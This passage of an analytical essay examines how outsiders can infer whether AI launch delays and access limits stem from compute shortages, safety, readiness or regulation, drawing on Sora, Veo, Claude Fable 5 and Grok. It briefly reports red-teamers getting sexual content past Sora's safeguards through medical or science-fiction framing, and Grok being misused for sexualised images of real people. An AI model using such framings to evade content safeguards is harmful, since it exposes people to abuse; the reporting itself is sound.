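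OpenAI launched Sora on 9 December for Plus and Pro subscribers, and there is evidence of progress on all three. It had built a much faster version, Sora Turbo, to replace the one from February. Red-teamers in nine countries had tested the product since September and made more than 15,000 videos. They found, for example, that users could get sexual content past the safeguards by giving it a medical or science-fiction setting, and could turn harmless uploads into deepfakes. OpenAI added protections before the release.

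None of this work was complete. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) admitted that the model "often generates unrealistic physics" and that the company was still trying to make it affordable for everyone. Instead of waiting, OpenAI launched with restrictions, and these are easier to explain than the date because each of them affected different people:

- OpenAI stopped creating new accounts because of heavy traffic, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). This affected newcomers whatever they wanted to make, and Crouse (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, found sign-ups open again by 16 December. A restriction that appears under heavy load and disappears within a week points to capacity.
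- Only a small group of testers could upload pictures of people. Other subscribers could make a video of a landscape but not of their neighbour, although the two need about the same computing. OpenAI said it would expand this feature as its protections against deepfakes improved. Safety is clearly the better explanation. The Decoder reported that only Pro subscribers could animate such pictures, so payment may have been a further gate.
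- Sora was not available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Altman blamed regulation but didn't say which rule was the problem. OpenAI opened Sora there at the end of February 2025.

The reason for the December launch remains uncertain. Sora came out 34 days after the US presidential election, which is consistent with OpenAI wanting to keep it out of the campaign. But Weil didn't mention the election when he answered five days before it, and a faster model and three months of red-teaming would also explain the timing. The exact day probably had a simpler cause, because OpenAI had planned a series of daily product announcements for that month and may have scheduled Sora to fit the series once the product was good enough.

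### The Sora 2 app

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2 in a new app for sharing short videos. OpenAI wrote that the model was more accurate about physics and easier to control than earlier versions, and that it produced dialogue and sound effects along with the picture. People could put themselves and, with permission, their friends into videos. The app opened by invitation in the United States and Canada, and users could invite others.

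Invitations of this kind are hard to interpret because they serve more than one purpose. They slow growth, which protects the servers. They also suit a social network, since an app for making videos with friends is dull if none of them has access. They are a weak safety measure because OpenAI didn't vet the people its users invited. The company controlled risk mainly through rules inside the app, such as requiring a person's consent before others could use their likeness.

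Even though users needed an invitation, the app passed a million downloads in under five days. A week after the launch, an OpenAI executive called the need for more compute the "number-one lesson" so far, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. OpenAI was raising money for data centres at the time, so he had a reason to stress this, but that much demand for video would strain almost any developer's capacity.

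OpenAI was less cautious about copyright. Film studios, actors and unions objected to the videos people were making with Sora 2, and OpenAI tightened its copyright controls only after the launch. It already knew about the problem, because it had blocked singing in ChatGPT a year earlier for the same reason. It evidently decided not to delay Sora 2 until the controls were finished.

### Google's Veo

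Google released its video generator, Veo, in similar steps. It previewed Veo in May 2024 for a few invited creators and put others on a waitlist. Subscribers to its $20 plan got video generation in the Gemini app in April 2025, when Google added Veo 2. That was 11 months after the preview, compared with almost ten for Sora.

Google designs its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest networks of data centres, while OpenAI rented most of its capacity. Their similar waits suggest that the cause was video generation itself more than a shortage at one company. But the waits don't show how much of the delay was due to compute and how much to safety, because for both companies video took a lot of compute to generate and was easy to misuse.

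The launch of Veo 3 points more clearly to a compute shortage. Google announced and released the model on the same day in May 2025, but only for US subscribers to AI Ultra, which cost $250 a month. By early July, it had opened Veo 3 to subscribers paying $20 a month in most of the world, with a limit of three videos a day. Google probably wouldn't have sold the model in May to anyone in the US who could pay if it still had serious doubts about safety. The price and the daily limit both look like ways to ration computing. The wait outside the US may also have had legal causes.

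### When, who and how much

The evidence supports different causes for different parts of each launch. The table lists the most likely cause of each part and what nobody outside the companies knows.

| Launch | When | Who | How much | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice, 2024 | July alpha: refusals and usability. September expansion: capacity and lessons from the alpha | Small alpha: testing. Plus plan: capacity or revenue. Europe later: regulation | Daily limit: capacity. No singing: copyright | How OpenAI chose the first users, which work finished last, why the camera took until December |
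| Sora, 2024 | Model quality, safety and capacity together | Paid plans and paused sign-ups: capacity. Europe later: regulation | Monthly allowance: capacity. Few uploads of people: safety | Which condition was the last to be met, and whether the election mattered |
| Sora 2 app, 2025 | No known delay | Invitations: capacity and the needs of a social app | Probably capacity | How fast OpenAI would have grown the app with more chips |
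| Veo 3, 2025 | No known delay | Most expensive plan first: capacity or revenue | Daily limit: capacity | Why other countries waited |

Capacity and safety are easier to recognise from a launch's limits than from its date. Every cause can affect the date, but a limit applies only to some people or uses, so we can compare what it restricts with what we would expect from each cause.

### Voice and video in 2026

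More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, counting those who only dictate. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, to paying and free users worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The company gave everyone access at about the same time and saved computing by giving free users a smaller version, whereas two years earlier it had made most people wait.

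GPT-Live launched without video and screen sharing, which were still available in the older voice modes. Like the 2024 safeguards, its safeguards work during speech, but besides ending the conversation, they can steer the model towards a safer answer or show the user a helpline.

Software developers got GPT-Live on 10 September, two months after ChatGPT users. A chip shortage would suggest the opposite order, since developers pay for what they use. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says the company had worked on ways for developers to control how the voice speaks and acts, so product work is the more likely cause.

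On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API.

OpenAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), mentioned a narrower focus and growing demand for compute, and said the researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics. Altman was blunter in an interview reported in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, saying that OpenAI had to concentrate its computing and product teams on a new generation of models and agents, and that "It's always about compute." Tangermann cited a Wall Street Journal report that executives wanted the chips for coding and business products, and that neither Sora's costs nor its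 copyright problems were the reason for the shutdown.

Sora was also losing users. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that downloads had fallen by 45% by January, while the app still used a lot of computing. Falling demand and a compute shortage fit together as explanations, since Sora was becoming a less attractive use of scarce chips just as agents were becoming a better one. OpenAI also gave up a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, which had agreed to license its characters for Sora. That suggests the computing Sora used was valuable to OpenAI.

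The headline of the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) connected the closure with concern about deepfakes. That concern was real, but it probably wasn't the deciding reason. OpenAI could have blocked videos of real people again, as it did for most users in 2024. It also planned to keep the API open for almost five months after the app closed, which it would not have done if it had considered the model too dangerous.

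## How developers explain delays, and when to believe them

Developers nearly always give a reason when they delay something, and the reason is often true. When OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024, it gave three reasons, all of which seem to have been real. But the company didn't say which one determined the release date, and nobody outside could work it out afterwards. An explanation is more useful if it makes a claim that later events could contradict, or if it would seriously harm the developer if it were false.

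### Five kinds of explanation

The table sorts explanations by how easily an outsider can check them, starting with the hardest.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" | Almost nothing, unless OpenAI released the same model unchanged |
| List of reasons without weights | Kevin Weil on Sora: model quality, safety and compute | Proof that all three were finished long before the launch |
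| Named threshold with results | GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" for cybersecurity | Outside tests that put the model well below the threshold |
| Condition for the next step | Fable 5 would become a standard part of subscriptions once Anthropic had enough capacity | Ample capacity arrives and the terms stay the same |
| Dated commitment | All Plus subscribers would get the new voice by autumn 2024 | The date passes |

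A vague standard is nearly useless as evidence. Only OpenAI knows what its standard was when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and it could change that standard without anyone noticing.

A list of reasons is a little better, because each is a separate claim, but most discoveries wouldn't refute the whole list. If OpenAI turned out to have finished Sora's safety work by August 2024, Weil could still attribute the delay to the model's quality and the supply of chips.

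OpenAI cited the Critical threshold to explain the limits on GPT-6 Astra. This explanation was easier for outsiders to check because they could compare it with the definition in OpenAI's policy and with the access rules at launch.

OpenAI's explanation is also easier to believe because it wrote the policy before it built the model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, defines a "governed pause" as one in which a developer stops before release and follows a rule it accepted in advance. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra fits this definition fairly well. The government's suspension of Fable 5 looked much the same from outside, since it also made the model unavailable, but it came after release and depended on an official's judgement.

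A condition for the next step is useful only if outsiders can tell when the developer has met it. Anthropic never gave a figure for "enough capacity" for Fable 5, so it can always say it doesn't have enough yet.

Release dates are the easiest claims to check, but checking them reveals little about what caused a delay. OpenAI met its autumn deadline for the voice mode without revealing what had delayed it.

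A developer could combine several of these by writing, for instance, that it already has the chips for its new agent, that 1 in 200 planted attacks still works, and that it will open the agent to everyone within two weeks of that rate falling to 1 in 1,000. If the rate then fell to 1 in 2,000 and the agent stayed closed for three months, safety would no longer explain the wait. Developers rarely write anything like this, probably because they want to be free to move a launch for other reasons.

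### What each side gains

A company that blames a delay on safety looks responsible, and its model looks powerful. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The card gave researchers a lot to examine, but it also signaled to potential customers that Anthropic had built something exceptional. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

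Citing safety can also harm a company. It may encourage officials to step in, and it raises the question of why the company built the model at all. Anthropic has already lost business over its principles. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its principles, but the dispute was about how customers use its models, so it is weak evidence of why any particular launch was late.

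A company that blames a delay on a chip shortage suggests that customers want more than it can supply, which helps when it is raising money. But it also admits a weakness, because a company whose data centres are late may have to delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing elsewhere, as Morningstar's analyst explained. The admission may also lead existing customers to leave. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company's admission of a shortage is therefore more believable when made to customers than to people who might fund its next data centre.

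In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A statement that cites both heavy demand and careful testing suits both audiences, which may be one reason developers so often list several causes for a delay without saying how much each contributed.

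Companies gain little by admitting that a product doesn't work, so Apple's statement that Siri was taking "longer than we thought" deserves more trust than most explanations for delays. Blaming a regulator is easier for a company because it shifts the fault and may help with lobbying. The regulator has the opposite interest, as the European Commission had in the dispute over Siri AI.

Rivals benefit if people think a competitor's caution is really a lack of chips, so their statements about Claude Mythos Preview need the same care as Anthropic's. Anonymous employees may know the reason for a delay, but they may also be trying to reverse a decision they argued against. Most of them see only part of a launch. A safety tester, for example, knows when the tests ended but may not know when the chips arrived.

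### Cheap talk and costly signals

In game theory, *cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false, such as "It didn't meet our bar." A *costly signal* is a statement or act that people can believe because the speaker would lose a lot by making it if it were false.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it doesn't follow through. The report describes four kinds:

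- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model before release.
- *Sunk costs* are built in from the start, as when a developer pays for a large testing facility.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, for example when a developer agrees to let others verify its systems for years.
- *Reducible costs* come first, but the developer can earn them back. A model that is easier to interpret costs more to build and may later attract customers.

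Tying hands works only if the commitment is hard to undo, and developers can rewrite their own policies. Khlaaf was responding to one such case, in which Anthropic amended a core safety principle as competition grew. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer can still change its safety framework, but it must now publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

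*Decoding Intentions* used a delayed release as an example of installment costs. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until another company had released a similar product. CSET argued that Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid the kind of rushed corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off, and that this made its commitment to safety more credible.

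The report compared this with the system card OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI was frank about the model's dangers in the card, but CSET considered it a less successful signal, partly because the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee.

Toner, who has since left the board, also called OpenAI's August 2026 pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

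### When waiting costs little

A delay is evidence of caution only if the developer loses something by waiting. Write c for the cost of the delay, b for the benefit of looking careful, and v for the value the developer itself puts on avoiding harm. It will delay if b + v is greater than c. A developer that doesn't care about harm has a v of zero, so it will delay only if b alone is greater than c. A delay therefore separates the careful developer from the careless one only when:

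b < c < b + v

A chip shortage can make it impossible to tell a careful developer from a careless one by whether it delays a launch. Suppose two developers, one careful and one careless, would each gain $100 million from looking careful, and the careful one would give up another $400 million to avoid harm. If the launch would earn $30 million a week, a ten-week delay costs $300 million, so the careful developer waits and the careless one launches. If each has only enough chips to serve a fifth of the demand, the delay costs $60 million and both wait.

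Anthropic's delay of Claude is open to this objection. Anthropic was a small company in 2022 and probably couldn't have served as many users as ChatGPT attracted. If so, it gave up less revenue by waiting than the size of the market suggests.

But waiting usually costs a developer money even during a shortage, because it could sell access to whoever will pay the most. It loses the difference between what those customers would pay and what the chips earn now. In the earlier example, a chip earned $180 an hour whether it ran Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so withholding Fable 5 would have cost no API revenue. If Fable 5 had earned three times as much per chip, waiting would have cost $360 an hour for every chip that could have run it.

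An early launch can also win customers who stay for years. ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot largely because it was early. By delaying Claude, Anthropic gave up a chance at that position, which it might have won even with a waitlist. CSET's view of the delay is therefore reasonable, though Anthropic may also have wanted time to improve the product. The delay didn't prevent the race, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway.

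During a compute shortage, pausing training can also cost a developer less money than it seems to, because it may be able to use the idle chips to serve paying customers. The developer still loses time on its next model while rivals keep training.

Outsiders can easily misjudge these costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently than governments do. A ten-week delay might look expensive to an official but cost very little to a company with no chips to spare.

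*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging an AI company's signals of good intentions by how hard they are to fake. A delayed launch is a weak signal by that test, because a company waiting for chips can say it is waiting for safety tests. A safeguard that turns away paying customers, or a halt to the company's own research, is harder to fake.

### Legal risks of a false explanation

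Some false explanations have been illegal in California since January 2026. SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

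The law covers less than this wording suggests. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also take one of a few forms, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists some exclusions, including information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The law would probably cover a false claim about a frontier model's ability to hack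 without human help, but probably not a false claim that a video generator was delayed because of deepfakes.

SB 53 may do more good through the records it requires. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years. So a developer that cites a threshold must publish something about its results, and investigators may later be able to compare its public account with the unredacted text.

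Now that the law requires a safety framework, having one is no longer a sign of caution. An outsider has to look at what the developer promises in it.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* pointed out that the safest way for a company to avoid a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is to say nothing about it. That could push companies towards vaguer explanations. The law hasn't silenced the largest ones so far, judging by how much OpenAI published about Astra.

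New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. Embarrassment would probably hurt a developer like Anthropic more than the fine, since the company took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

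Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may be able to see when a company finished its safety tests, which outsiders usually can't. But an audit of safety practices doesn't have to cover chip deliveries, so it may not show whether safety testing or a chip shortage delayed a launch.

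US securities law covers more subjects because its purpose is to protect investors. A false statement about chips, demand or a launch date can break the law if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rules against fraud apply to private share sales too, but a public listing creates many more people who could sue. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who sue over a false statement in the registration document generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, but those who sue for fraud over an interview or a blog post have to show intent or recklessness.

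### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company had to state on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not judged the document's accuracy. Anthropic can be sued if the prospectus is wrong, which is the reason to trust it.

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November supports its claims about a shortage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the filing puts the company's short-term computing at $5.0 billion for one quarter. Anthropic buys this computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and it costs more than the long-term kind. A company with plenty of idle chips would have no reason to pay extra for more. The purchases are therefore better evidence of a shortage than anything Anthropic wrote in a launch post, though they don't show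 which products were short of chips.

The figures also show how much a shortage depends on the company's priorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, Kahn reported. Moving an eighth of the research money to customer computing would have raised spending there by about half. So when Anthropic says it lacks capacity, it means the capacity left over after research, much as Altman did in 2025.

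Outsiders can also use the filing to check later claims about shortages. Anthropic has two computing agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice. The first could end by early April 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic blames a delay on a shortage next spring, people can check whether it lost the chips covered by that agreement.

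Anthropic has also committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years, and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. If that capacity arrives and demand is lower than expected, holding a model back will mean paying for idle chips. It would then be easier to believe the company when it says a delay is for safety than it was during the 2026 shortage.

The filing is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would delay a model for safety. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages list possible threats to the business. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show what Anthropic would do about the threats.

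After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, the company won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Anthropic has reason to understate its caution to investors, who may dislike it when it is expensive, and to stress it to the public.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of responsible AI development. This makes an expensive safety delay easier to defend to shareholders, but it also makes safety a convenient explanation for delays that have other causes.

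### Motives the rules don't reach

These laws mainly cover facts and risks, and it's hard to sue someone over a motive. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a merger case, the US Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for giving false reasons for a decision. But a hidden motive alone doesn't make them liable if what they said about the deal was true.

By the same logic, a developer that is still testing for safety while it waits for chips can safely cite the tests.

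Other claims about motive are probably out of reach too:

- A company can list safety first among several true reasons when capacity mattered more.
- It can call a model "not ready" without defining the word.
- It can exaggerate its concern about deepfakes, impersonation or privacy, because SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk and investors may not care about the difference.
- It can give a false reason for leaving one feature out of one subscription plan, if the matter is too small to affect investors.
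- It can often decline to give a reason at all.

A company takes a bigger legal risk if it claims that safety is the *only* reason for delaying a major launch. If its chips are still months away, that claim is false and hides the shortage from investors.

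## What outsiders can infer from the pattern of access

Outsiders can see who has access to a new capability, on what terms, and when those terms change, though they rarely see a developer's chip schedule or the notes from a release meeting. Capacity, safety, readiness and outside permission affect the terms differently, so outsiders can often infer the likely reason access is limited.

### Questions to ask about a launch

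Start by splitting the launch into gates. One announcement can include a subscription tier, a list of vetted organisations, a weekly limit and a list of countries, each with its own cause. Then ask six questions about each gate:

1. Who gets in, and what do they have to prove? A card payment proves that someone has money, while an application form may ask for an employer and a purpose.
2. What does the developer withhold? It helps to compare two requests that need about the same computing and see whether the developer allows only one of them.
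3. Does paying more buy access? The most useful case is a customer who can pay and still gets turned away.
4. Do the limits follow the clock or a border?
5. What changed just before access widened? The list should include new chips, cheaper models, new safeguards, decisions by regulators and launches by rivals.
6. Were the developer's other products short of capacity at the time? Outages and tighter limits elsewhere are the easiest signs to find.

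It is best to answer these questions before reading the developer's explanation, which can make one cause seem obvious. It also helps to keep dated copies of help pages. Anthropic changed the subscription terms for Claude Fable 5 four times in July 2026, and someone who read only the final version would have missed most of the evidence.

The table gives a rough idea of how often to expect each observation if a given cause were responsible for the gate.

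| Observation | Capacity | Safety | Readiness | Permission | Main false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by payment tier, no vetting | Common | Rare | Possible | Rare | Taking a wish for revenue for a chip shortage |
| Vetting by employer or purpose | Rare | Common | Possible | Possible | Taking sales screening for a safety check |
| Only risky abilities missing | Rare | Common | Rare | Possible | Taking protection from rivals or lawsuits for safety |
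| Tighter limits at busy hours | Common | Rare | Rare | Rare | Assuming the shortage also explains who got in |
| Access stops at a border | Rare | Rare | Possible | Common | Blaming the law for missing languages |
| No access at any price | Rare | Possible | Common | Possible | Taking a failed safety test for an unfinished product |
| Limits ease after new chips arrive | Common | Rare | Rare | Rare | Overlooking a new safeguard from the same week |
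| Other products under strain | Common | Possible | Possible | Possible | Assuming an old shortage still continues |

Revenue has no column because it isn't a condition that a launch has to meet, but it can produce the same payment tiers as a shortage. Busy-hour limits and strain on other products are the best signs that the cause is a shortage rather than revenue.

### Weighing the evidence

Most launches produce several observations, and some of them conflict. *Bayes' rule* is a formula for combining them:

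P(cause | observation) = P(observation | cause) × P(cause) / P(observation)

P(cause) is the *prior*, the probability we gave the cause before the observation. P(observation | cause) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observation if that cause is the right one. To get P(observation), we multiply each cause's prior by its likelihood and add the products. Dividing each product by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

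Suppose a developer demonstrates an agent in March. In April it opens the agent to subscribers on its most expensive plan, in every country where it does business, without requiring them to apply. In June it brings new servers online and raises the agent's usage limits a few days later, without announcing any new safeguards. Because the April launch was worldwide, a wait for outside permission is unlikely to explain the gradual release, so the calculation leaves that cause out.

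| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of payment tier | Probability after payment tier | Likelihood of limits easing | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Readiness | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

For the payment tier, the three products are 0.24, 0.06 and 0.09, which add up to 0.39. The new probability for capacity is 0.24 / 0.39, or about 0.62. The probabilities after April become the priors for June, and the same steps raise the probability for capacity to 0.89.

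A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one cause than under another. The payment tier is three times as probable under capacity as under safety, and the easing of limits is five times as probable. Multiplied together, these ratios give 15, so the odds of capacity against safety rise from 4 to 3 before the launch to 20 to 1 in June. A blog post promising to "expand thoughtfully" would barely change the odds, because a developer could write it whatever the cause.

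Someone who knows this developer as unusually cautious might start with a probability of 0.6 for safety and 0.2 each for capacity and readiness. After the same two observations, they would still put the probability of capacity at 0.77.

The likelihoods are harder to defend than the priors. They are guesses, because nobody has a large collection of launches with known causes from which to count how often each pattern occurs. The calculation is still useful because people have to state their guesses to do it, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see how much difference that makes.

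Leaving out a possible cause also distorts the result. Suppose we add revenue as a cause, with a prior of 0.2, and shrink the other priors in proportion. A company seeking revenue would very probably sell access by tier (0.8) but would have no special reason to raise limits when new servers open (0.1). The posterior probability of capacity is then 0.77 instead of 0.89, and that of revenue is 0.13.

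### Signals that repeat each other

Suppose the same developer also sets a weekly message limit that rises with the price of the plan. This looks like a third piece of evidence for a shortage. If we give it the same likelihoods as the payment tier, the probability of a shortage rises from 0.89 to 0.95.

But a company that sells access by tier will nearly always offer more use on the expensive tiers, whatever its reason for having them. If the chance of this is 0.9 under all three causes once we know about the tiers, the message limit doesn't favor any of them, and the probability that capacity is the cause stays at 0.89. Counting the limit as separate evidence would wrongly halve the remaining doubt.

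The likelihood should therefore be the chance of the new observation given the cause *and* everything already observed. Likewise, ten news articles that repeat one spokesperson's statement should count as one statement.

### One gate at a time

Bayes' rule in this form works only if the candidate causes exclude one another. "Chips were short" and "safety work was unfinished" can both be true, so they aren't suitable. "Capacity was the last condition met at this gate" is better because, barring a tie, only one condition can be last.

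Mixing evidence from different gates can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the invented developer also reserves the agent's ability to find software flaws for vetted security teams. Reasonable likelihoods for this restriction might be 0.02 under capacity, 0.5 under safety and 0.05 under readiness. If we add it to the earlier evidence as if the whole launch had one cause, the probability of capacity falls to 0.41 and that of safety rises to 0.51, so the two look about equally likely.

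If we treat the gates separately, capacity probably explains the payment tier and usage limits, with a probability of 0.89. For the reserved ability, we return to the original priors and use only the evidence about that gate, which gives a probability of 0.87 that safety is the explanation.

Fable 5 had gates like these on its first day. Subscribers had a payment deadline, and anyone who wanted its less restricted version, Mythos 5, had to be vetted. The question of whether the launch as a whole was about chips or safety would have had no good answer.

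### Changing one constraint

The strongest evidence comes when one constraint changes and the others stay fixed. If access widens after new chips arrive and nothing else has changed, a lack of capacity was limiting access. If access stays the same, either something else was limiting it or there weren't enough new chips.

A computing deal in May 2026 came close to a test of this kind. Anthropic had been rationing access, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. It then announced that it would get access to all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. The same day, without mentioning any new safeguards, it doubled the five-hour limits in its programming tool Claude Code for paid plans, removed the tool's tighter busy-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised API limits for its Opus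 models.

This is good evidence that a chip shortage had caused those limits. It isn't a perfect test, because Anthropic raised the limits immediately, while the chips were due over the following weeks. But Anthropic also credited other recent computing deals, so some of the added capacity may already have been available.

The new chips did not lead to public access for every model. Claude Mythos Preview, which had gone to about 150 organisations since April, was still not public in June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). A simple compute shortage is therefore a less likely reason for the restriction, although a model that is expensive to run might have needed more chips than one deal supplied.

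Comparing groups of users can serve the same purpose as comparing dates, as with Siri AI on Macs and iPhones in the EU.

Outsiders can't infer the reason for a change in access from its timing when several things change at once. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced a new classifier and new limits for subscribers on the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether users got the model back because the classifier worked or because officials had changed their minds.

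Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions. This suggests that the government cared about more than the classifier.

Cases where only one explanation fits will probably stay rare, because developers like to announce improvements together and teams working towards a shared launch date tend to finish at about the same time. OpenAI's Dots reached Plus subscribers after the company had found cheaper models and spent two months making the product more reliable. If it had done only one of these, the reason for the wider access would be much clearer.

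### Grok's paywall

A limit on access can also be poorly matched to the reason for it. In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images on the social network X. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a researcher who analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

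On 9 January, Grok's account on X began refusing image requests from people without a subscription and sending them a link to buy one. The safety argument was that subscribers are easier to trace. *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted that only people who had given full account and payment details could use the feature. X later called the restriction an "extra layer of protection", according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

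Critics didn't think it was much of a safeguard. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing an offender helps only after the image exists. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister said X had merely turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, called it a "money grab" and said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

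The paywall also covered requests made to Grok's account, but any user could still alter a picture through an "edit image" button on X, Gold reported in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation*. Still, explicit deepfakes from Grok became noticeably less common after the change, as one would expect when most users lose access.

Public pressure is the most likely trigger for this gate, which came days after an international outcry, while regulators in several countries were investigating. Its terms alone would suggest a chip shortage or an attempt to sell subscriptions, because users could pay for access and non-subscribers lost harmless pictures along with harmful ones. Because of cases like this, the invented example gave a payment tier a likelihood of 0.2 under safety instead of zero.

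On 14 January, X announced a restriction that looked much more like a safeguard because it targeted a harmful use. It blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The earlier paywall had restricted users who hadn't paid, whatever they wanted to make.

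xAI may well have introduced the paywall because of the harm. But that doesn't make it an effective protection, so an outsider should ask separately why a company added a gate and whether the gate reduces the risk.

### What independent evaluators can establish

Outside testers can see things that customers can't. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their role as confirming or adding evidence to claims about a model's critical safety capabilities and the measures that reduce risk. With good access, they can find out whether a model can break into a protected system and whether its safeguards stop an attacker who asks it to.

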